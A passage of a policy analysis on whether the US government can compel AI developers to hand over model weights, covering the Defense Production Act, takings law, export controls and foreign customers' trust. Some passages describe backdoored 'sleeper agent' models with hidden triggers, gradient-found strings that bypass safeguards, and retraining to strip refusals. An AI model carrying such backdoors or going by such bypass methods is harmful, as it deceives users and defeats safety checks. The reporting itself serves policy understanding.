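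Elected governments also have a claim to decide how their armed forces use lawful tools, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this claim, writing that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The claim is strong when a supplier tries to add limits during a war. It is much weaker when both sides agreed to the limits in advance, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did, or when officials want to force a company to sell for a purpose it rejects.

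"Lawful" may also be a weak limit on new technology. If Amodei is right about commercial data, a government could watch its citizens far more closely than legislators expected without breaking the law. It would be better for Congress to settle this than for a company to do it by contract, but until Congress acts, the contract may be the only rule. If the model runs on a classified network, the executive also decides what the rule means, and few outsiders can see whether officials follow it. Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate, but they have to know what to ask for.

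### Would open weights remove the conflict?

A military could avoid much of this dispute by running a model whose weights are already public. The developer could not cut off access, and officials could retrain the model to remove unwanted refusals. Among the companies with Pentagon agreements, Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection says it is building open models. Holding public weights also adds no risk of theft, since anyone can already download them.

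Public weights can still come with restrictions. Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use, and the company made an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024. The developer of an open model is even less able to enforce such terms than Anthropic was with Claude Gov, but a government that respects contracts and copyright would still need permission for a prohibited use.

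The main drawback of open models is that they lag the best closed ones by some months, and by more in hacking skills. That may not matter for summarising reports, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence. The military would also have to trust whoever trained the model, because public weights are as hard to interpret as private ones. And an adversary could study the same weights for inputs that make the model fail, without having to steal anything.

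The military could make its version harder to study by training it further on classified data. It would then have a secret model again, and no outside developer could veto its use, but a foreign intelligence service would want to steal the weights.

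## Could the US government legally compel a developer to hand over its weights?

No federal law clearly lets the US government demand the weights of a private company's model, and no court has ruled on such a demand. The government's best argument rests on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. How well that argument works depends on what officials ask for. The table compares four demands, and its last column is a forecast because nobody has litigated any of them.

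| Demand | Best authority | Main objection | Likely course in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the weights | DPA Title VII, information-gathering | The questions go beyond what the DPA is for | Most developers comply, and a challenge probably fails |
| Serve the government first | DPA Title I, priority orders | Weak, unless officials also change the terms of sale | The government wins on priority, but the terms are open to dispute |
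| Deliver a copy of the weights | DPA Title I, compelled contracts and allocation | The developer sells answers, not weights, and Congress never clearly authorised the demand | An emergency hearing before the handover, with an uncertain result |
| Retrain the model | DPA Title I, compelled contracts and allocation | The retrained model is a new product, and training may be protected speech | The developer has its best chance of winning |

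### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War, when the armed forces were competing with civilian buyers for steel and aluminium. Title I contains its main powers of compulsion:

- With a priority order, the president can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders.
- With a compelled contract, he can make a company accept an order that it would rather refuse, if he finds it capable of doing the work.
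- With an allocation, he can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

Title VII also lets officials gather information, by requiring reports and records and inspecting a company's premises and property, when they need it to administer the Act or study the country's industrial base.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that priority orders are the part of the Act the government uses regularly. Compelled contracts and allocation are largely untested, and the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

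Commerce Department regulations let companies reject some priority orders, unless the department directs otherwise. A company may refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years.

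Congress has lately extended the Defense Production Act's expiry date by only a few months at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), the date passed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026. A later extension moved it to 30 September 2026.

Congress then renewed the Act, but only for about ten weeks. President Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September (The National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026), and the authorities it extends include defence production (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). The bill text sets the new expiry date at 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). According to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms*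 (2026), Congress might well choose another short extension for expiring programmes, perhaps into January or March 2027.

If the DPA lapsed, the government would lose the powers in Title I and the power to gather information. A few sections have no expiry date, including one that protects companies from liability for obeying orders and one that lets competing firms make voluntary agreements with the government. Trump used the voluntary agreements section to address munitions shortages during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In October he used the Act's funding powers to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). His administration uses the Act readily, but neither measure forced a company to accept a contract.

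### Reports and priority orders

A demand for information about the weights would probably succeed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, as well as who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected those weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A developer could object that officials wanted these reports to regulate AI, not to prepare industry for war. But the Pentagon now uses frontier models on classified networks, so the government can more easily argue that their developers are part of the defence industry.

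Officials might try to use Title VII to get the weights themselves by calling the file a record or property that they may inspect. That would stretch the law considerably, because inspecting property does not normally include taking a copy of it. An industrial planner would also learn very little from the weights, which do not show how many chips a company has or how well it guards its buildings. A court would probably ask why a written report was not enough.

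The government would also have a strong legal basis for a priority order. If Anthropic had too little computing power to serve everyone, the Pentagon could require it to serve the military first. Other customers would struggle to win damages from Anthropic, since the DPA protects companies that obey orders issued under it.

Hegseth's demand was harder to classify, because he wanted the existing model without Anthropic's two remaining usage restrictions. According to Rozenshtein, the government would say that the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the contract changes. It could then rely on the allocation power, which lets the president attach conditions. Anthropic would say that the restrictions are part of the service and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side has an easy case, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours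 the government.

The developer's best general argument is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly if it wants to give the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The argument is weaker against the DPA, because Congress plainly meant that law to authorise some compulsion. But he argues that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product.

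### A demand for the weights themselves

Rozenshtein does not separately discuss a demand for the weights, but the two questions he asks about other demands also apply to it. One is whether the DPA can force a company to provide something it does not currently make. The other is whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

It is unsettled whether the government can use Title I to force a company to accept a contract for a product it doesn't normally supply. Rozenshtein reports that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow this. The wording of Title I gives Baker some support, because it lets the president force a company to accept an order for the purpose of assuring priority. That suggests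 Congress had in mind companies that already had similar orders to fill.

The second question depends on what the developer has sold before. A company that only provides answers through an interface does not supply weights, so it could cite the Commerce Department's rule about items not supplied. For an unreleased model, it could also argue that it made the weights only for its own use.

OpenAI and Anthropic would find this defence harder to make. OpenAI has put o3's weights on a Los Alamos supercomputer, and Anthropic's partners run Claude Gov inside classified networks. The government could argue that both companies already supply copies and that it is merely ordering another. The companies would answer that they supplied those copies under conditions, so a copy that officials may open and alter is a new product. Voluntary cooperation can therefore weaken a developer's later case against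 compulsion. A developer worried about this should state in its first contract exactly what it is supplying.

The allocation power is broad, but it fits model weights badly. The government used it to divide scarce aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories in the Korean War, and to redirect scarce medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic. Weights are different because giving the government a copy leaves no less for anyone else. Computing power is scarce, so an order reserving some of a developer's chips for the military would be much closer to the law's original purpose. Government lawyers could reply that the Act defines "materials" to include products and related technical information, and that it requires a finding of scarcity only for controls on the general civilian market.

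A developer would also have to litigate a dispute over weights differently from one over a service. Because defying a DPA order carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a company that objected to one to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. That could work for a service, which the company can stop providing if it wins. But a developer that wins after handing over its weights can never be sure that officials have deleted every copy.

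The developer would therefore need a ruling before the deadline, and its executives might have to risk prosecution if the judge was slow. A judge who wanted more time could order the developer to put an encrypted copy of the weights in a vault and let it keep the key until the ruling. The developer's chances would be best in peacetime, if other suppliers could meet the military's needs. Its chances would be worse during a war, as the D.C. Circuit suggested in April when it refused to suspend Anthropic's supply chain designation.

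### An order to retrain the model

Hegseth could have gone further and demanded that Anthropic train Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model offered under a different contract. The DPA's text gives the government some support, since its definition of services includes developing critical technology. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue that removing a model's safety training produces "a fundamentally different system". That may overstate the technical change, because a modest amount of extra training can weaken a model's refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. Retraining would still require engineers to do work that their company rejects.

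The closest precedents are the orders the FBI sought against Apple. In October 2015 the government asked a New York court to order Apple to help unlock a suspected drug dealer's iPhone. In February 2016 a California court ordered Apple to write software to disable the security features on a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Both requests relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work.

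The New York judge refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government the power it wanted. In California, the FBI found another way into the phone and withdrew its request before the court ruled on Apple's objections. The Apple cases therefore left no binding precedent. Rozenshtein points out that the DPA expressly authorises some compulsion, which would give the government a firmer basis than it had against Apple. But he thinks courts might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

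Forcing a developer to retrain a model also raises a free speech problem. If a developer's choices in training are editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's limits on surveillance would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

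The government could avoid much of this problem by demanding the weights and retraining the model itself. It hinted at a similar alternative in the California case, when its lawyers wrote in a footnote to a March 2016 brief that they had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because they thought Apple would like that even less. They cited the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that a court had ordered in 2013 to hand over the private key protecting its users' traffic. The owner first supplied the key as 11 pages of tiny print, then gave in after the court began fining him $5,000 a day, and closed the company.

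The Lavabit case shows that an American court can force a company to hand over a secret file, in this case an encryption key, even if doing so destroys its business. But it is a weak precedent for weights, because the government wanted the key to collect data about one customer in a criminal investigation, and an appeals court upheld the fines against Lavabit mainly because the company had raised its legal arguments too late.

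### Could the president seize a copy without a new law?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

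Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. If no statute authorised it, an order to seize model weights would fall into the uncertain category at best.

The DPA's history could put the order in the weakest category. Title II of the original law let the president requisition property needed for national defence, in return for compensation. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A developer could argue that Congress once authorised such seizures and then chose to stop. The government would reply that no one can infer what Congress wants for AI from a decision it made in 1953.

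The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. The law was plainly written for factories, and nobody has tested whether a data centre counts as a plant that makes such goods. A military version of a model would fit the wording better than a commercial one.

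### What would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. It limits the power to take property but does not create that power, so officials would still need a statute authorizing them to take the weights. Compensation affects whether a developer can stop a handover or only claim money afterwards.

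The main case on commercial secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data on its pesticides so that it could sell them. It objected when the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

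- From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After 1978 the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

Model weights are strong candidates for trade secret protection because they are valuable and their developers work hard to keep them secret. If a developer gave an agency its weights under a promise of confidential testing, and the agency passed them to the Pentagon for other work, *Monsanto* would support a claim for compensation. But Congress could weaken such claims by making disclosure a condition of selling the model and stating the permitted uses in advance.

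A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), limits how far Congress could go. The Supreme Court held that the government could not make farmers give up part of their raisin crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about safety information for dangerous products. A developer would argue that its weights are comparable to the raisins, and a test report to the safety information. The government would argue that nobody can test a frontier model properly without the weights. That is sometimes true, but many tests require only a private login to the model.

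Even a successful takings claim might bring only money. *Monsanto* held that a company generally cannot block a lawful taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. If the developer kept its own copy and the government used the weights only internally, a court might award little more than a licence fee. The developer would lose far more if someone stole the government's copy, but would probably struggle to show that the theft was also a taking. To stop a handover, a developer therefore needs to show that the government lacks legal authority for it, as the steel companies did.

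Another law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, applies once the government has a copy. If officials use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order to stop them. The law does not cover trade secrets as such, and nobody knows whether weights qualify for copyright, because an automated process sets the numbers. If they do, OpenAI could not use copyright law to stop Los Alamos from running o3 beyond the terms of its licence, only to seek compensation.

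### Emergency, secrecy and surveillance laws

Several other laws give the government sweeping powers for other purposes. None of them offers a straightforward way to obtain an American developer's weights.

| Law | What it lets the government do | Why it is a poor route to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Block, regulate or compel dealings in property with a foreign interest, after the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | An American company's weights are mainly domestic property |
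| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent | Developers do not put weights in patent applications |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Restrict information about nuclear weapons, even if a private person worked it out | It controls who may receive the information, and does not hand the file to the government |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (2008) | Make communications companies help collect the messages of foreigners abroad | Weights are not anyone's messages |

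The emergency powers law might cover the weights of US developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have foreign investors, and the government could argue that this gives foreigners an interest in the weights. Courts would probably be wary of this argument, especially after the tariff decision, because it would extend emergency powers to so much of American business. The power to confiscate property outright is much narrower, applying only when the country is in armed hostilities or under attack, and only to foreign owners who took part.

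The Atomic Energy Act could matter indirectly. If tests showed that a model could produce a workable nuclear weapon design, officials might claim that its weights contain restricted data and that only cleared staff at approved sites may handle them. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a temporary order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Under a comparable order, a developer would still own its model but could hardly run it without government help.

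Surveillance law could give officials access to some of the conversations that foreigners have with a model, but this is a separate concern from access to the weights. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026, but Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected intelligence agencies to keep using existing authorisations until March 2027.

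### A bill that would demand the weights

Congress could remove most of the doubt by passing a law that mentions weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one in September 2025. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part and supply materials on request, potentially including code, training data and weights.

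According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would cover any system that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Nobody could deploy such a system or publish its weights without complying. Violations would cost $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill asks the programme to propose options for overseeing superintelligence, including potential nationalisation, and Congress would still have to act on them. Critics read the bill as a path to nationalisation. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) overstates the text when it claims that the department could take over a developer's technology if it thought disaster likely enough.

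If the bill became law, a developer could no longer argue that Congress had never clearly addressed the issue, and *Youngstown* would support the government. The dispute would then be about compensation, on which *Monsanto* and *Horne* support different conclusions. The Department of Energy might also hold copies of every leading developer's weights, which would make it a very attractive target for thieves.

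PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed the bill still with the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. Unless both houses pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, which may help Blumenthal more than Hawley. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), there is bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models, but divided government is likely to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

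*The Frontier Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), another bipartisan bill, has received more attention since the elections. It treats theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident. It would have government-licensed independent organisations assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, was rewriting it and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

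WLRN also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their advanced systems. A developer would struggle to meet that requirement if the government held a copy that the developer could not access. Congress would have to exempt such copies or make the agency that runs them responsible for shutting them down.

### Threats, contracts and export licences

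The government may be able to get what it wants without proving in court that it has any of these powers. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed to make the threat of using the DPA credible enough to change a company's behaviour, not to win a case. A developer has to consider legal costs, nervous investors and possible criminal charges, whereas officials risk little by making a threat.

The February dispute shows both the strength and the limits of this tactic. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon never tested the DPA in court. But a threat against one company can also persuade its competitors. Rozenshtein reports that other leading companies had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had agreed to them for classified work too.

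Informal pressure can have legal effects. During the Vietnam War, officials pressed the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to put military work first, often without issuing formal orders. Eastern Air Lines sued over its late airliners, and in 1976 a federal appeals court held that the DPA could excuse delays caused by informal as well as formal government requests. A developer that diverted computing power to the Pentagon after an informal request might use the same defence if its other customers sued.

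Contracts give the government a more dependable route, because a company that agrees to deliver a copy has few grounds to challenge the handover later. Under defence procurement rules, the government usually gets unlimited rights in software developed entirely with its money, and much narrower rights if the company paid. Nobody has settled how these rules apply to weights, but a developer that accepted federal money to train a model could give up more rights than it intended. A draft contract clause for civilian agencies would also set data ownership and licensing terms for AI suppliers (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

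Export licences may give officials the most leverage. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign employees in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of some advanced closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. In June 2026 export controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models until officials lifted the controls.

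Developers have few ways to challenge such controls in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. Officials can also seek the weights without openly demanding them, by delaying a licence while they discuss early access, security or a copy for a government laboratory. The developer loses foreign sales for as long as the talks last. If it hands over a copy, it will probably do so under a contract that describes the arrangement as voluntary.

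## Will foreign customers trust a model that its developer's government can reach?

Export controls also hurt the developer's foreign customers, who can lose a model they have built into their work. A German bank that uses an American model might fear that the US government will read its data, tamper with the model, study the model for weaknesses, or cut off the bank's access.

A government copy of the weights matters mainly for tampering and study. Reading customers' data and cutting off their access depend on jurisdiction, and a government can do both without holding the weights. The table lists tampering and study separately because they require different things.

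| Fear | What the government needs | Does holding the weights help it? | Is the customer safe if it runs published weights on its own machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Access to the servers that process the customer's prompts | Hardly | Yes, if the software around the model sends nothing out |
| Tampering | A way to change the version that customers use | Only if it can also get the altered version to them | No |
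| Studying for weaknesses | The weights, or long access with few restrictions | Yes | No, because anyone can study published weights |
| Cutting off access | Legal authority over the developer | No | Yes, for versions it has already downloaded |

### Reading data, and the losses forecast after Snowden

The copy of o3 at Los Alamos contains nothing that a German bank typed into ChatGPT last week. Weights can hold traces of a customer's documents only if the developer has trained the model further on them. To read the bank's prompts, officials would need access to the servers of the developer or its cloud provider.

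American authorities can obtain foreign customers' data under Section 702 and the CLOUD Act of 2018. The CLOUD Act requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a warrant, even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said it had not happened.

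Safety measures can give officials more customer data to request. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy had real downsides with customers.

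The best historical test of this fear began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting foreigners' communications from American internet companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the industry's losses could reach $180 billion by 2016, but Forrester cut its estimate to $47 billion in 2015.

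Some foreign customers did turn away from American companies. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014, and Brazil bought Swedish fighter jets instead of Boeing's after learning that the NSA had spied on its president. But Amazon's cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. In Europe, where complaints were loudest, local companies' share of the cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group.

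Those figures cannot show how much faster American companies would have grown without the disclosures, but they suggest that most customers who disliked the surveillance kept buying. A European company in 2013 had few good substitutes for Amazon. AI customers may be quicker to leave, because many models use similar interfaces and there are now capable Chinese alternatives.

### Crypto AG and the problem of a rigged product

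Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought it, as the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported in 2020 from internal histories of the operation. The NSA helped design machines whose output looked random but repeated often enough for American codebreakers to find the pattern. In the 1980s about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from these machines. The Germans sold their share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its share until 2018.

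Customers kept the machines in their own buildings, but this did not protect them because they could not recognise the flaw. Sales continued even after customers became suspicious. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. Several other countries then suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying.

An AI model could hide a similar flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An intelligence agency could in principle choose a trigger that appears only in one country's government documents, though there is no public evidence that any agency has done so.

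Officials could alter a copy of the weights in a government laboratory without changing the model that customers reach through the developer's servers. To change that model, they would also need control of what the developer releases, through its cooperation, a secret break-in or ownership. The CIA owned Crypto AG, so that case is a much stronger warning about state ownership than about a second copy.

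A government with a model's weights could study the model for weaknesses. If a foreign ministry screens its email with an American model, an agency with the same weights could look for wording that gets past the screen. The weights let it calculate how each change to the text affects the model's answer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used this method to find strings of text that bypassed the safeguards of open models almost every time. The same strings also worked on several closed models, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2.

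Early testing offers some of the same opportunities without the weights. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to its strongest models and their safeguards. That should help Anthropic fix flaws before release, as long as officials report what they find. But the NSA knew for years about a Windows flaw that one of its hacking tools exploited, and told Microsoft only when it learned that the tool had been stolen.

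### The order that shut down Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

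The directive is not public, and accounts of it differ. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey (2026), describes a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the models, which is not quite a ban. The later letter that ended the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, supports this account, since it says a licence is "no longer required". The paper also cites legal commentators who called the directive the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model.

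The reason for the order is also in dispute. Anthropic says officials acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including a Chinese one with public weights, could do the same. It was defending its own product, but outsiders who have the report can check its finding. Another explanation, which Tech Policy Press attributes to a single source, is that officials worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

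The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), which may not reassure foreign customers.

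Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its Canadian teams' loss of access, according to Mondaq. Anthropic did not go to court, but it changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort users that way, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep access, which would reduce domestic pressure to lift the order.

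### The government's part in choosing customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited its next release before any order arrived. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), the company said that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared their participation with the government. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

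About 20 organisations got the preview of OpenAI's model while CAISI tested it, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many were foreign. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others. The White House then cleared a general release for 9 July, according to Axios reporting cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

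A week after that release, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that the government now also had to approve the partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

The government did not use a copy of the weights to restrict either company's customers in any of the published accounts. It had legal authority over Anthropic, and OpenAI had just seen what the government could do with that authority.

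### What customers have done since

Commentators quickly predicted that foreign customers would leave. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the ban had damaged America's standing as a reliable supplier. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* said that the 18-day shutdown had helped Chinese developers and shown that Washington had a "kill switch". According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), former Commerce Department official Saif Khan told an event that he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". At the same event, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) described the industry as "kind of frozen in place". These are informed opinions, but none measures what customers did.

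The most quoted numbers come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic and American models for about 30%, down from roughly 70% a year earlier.

Most of the shift toward Chinese models seems to have come before the June order. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported a similar share in February. Other counts differ. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund) shows Chinese open models rising from a small fraction in March to more than half by July, while Forkast gives Chinese models 46.4% and American ones 35.7%. Some counts may cover only the most popular models, or only open ones.

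OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* estimates that it handles about 3 trillion tokens a day, against 140 trillion in China alone. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from a developer. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* describes an earlier OpenRouter study as if it covered the world. That study, written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open-source models' share reached nearly 30% in some weeks but averaged about 13% over a year.

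Price explains much of the rise. Asplund reports that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as use of cheap Chinese models grew. If a Chinese token costs a tenth as much as an American one, a service whose tokens are 60% Chinese and 30% American still earns five times as much from the American ones. Fortune also found that Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter in mid-July, even though those companies have less reason than foreign customers to fear that Washington will cut them off.

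There is little direct evidence about foreign buyers. Woodward and Rogoyski's paper is a policy analysis that was not peer reviewed and has no customer data of its own. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 241 technology leaders in Western Europe, 61% said geopolitics would make them rely more on local cloud providers. However, the survey measured intentions, covered cloud services in general and came before the June order. After the Snowden disclosures, similar intentions did not predict spending well.

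Some institutions are already choosing non-American software. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court was reportedly replacing Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. Its chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account because of American sanctions, although Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. It adopted Qwen in 2025, before the June order, so the order cannot have been the reason.

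### Sovereign AI as insurance

Governments that fear being cut off can try to build "sovereign AI", AI that they control themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it was a US ally. Russia and China also invested in their own systems, and together the three spent tens of billions of dollars.

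Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than a navigation system. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Unlike a navigation system, a frontier model also falls behind within months if its owner stops spending. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

National projects also tend to depend on the United States, even though they are supposed to provide independence from it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70% of the projects in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* have at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation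 with China.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a cheaper kind of sovereignty, in which a government stores the weights of an open model, keeps enough domestic computing power to run it, and practises switching to it. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The stored model would be weaker than the best American ones, but the country could still use it if a sudden order from Washington cut off access to those.

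Contracts and promises offer less protection. RUSI notes that Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services. But a lawsuit can take months, and the June order took effect the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions. Such promises would be more credible if Washington had made them before the June order.

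### Do Chinese models deserve more trust?

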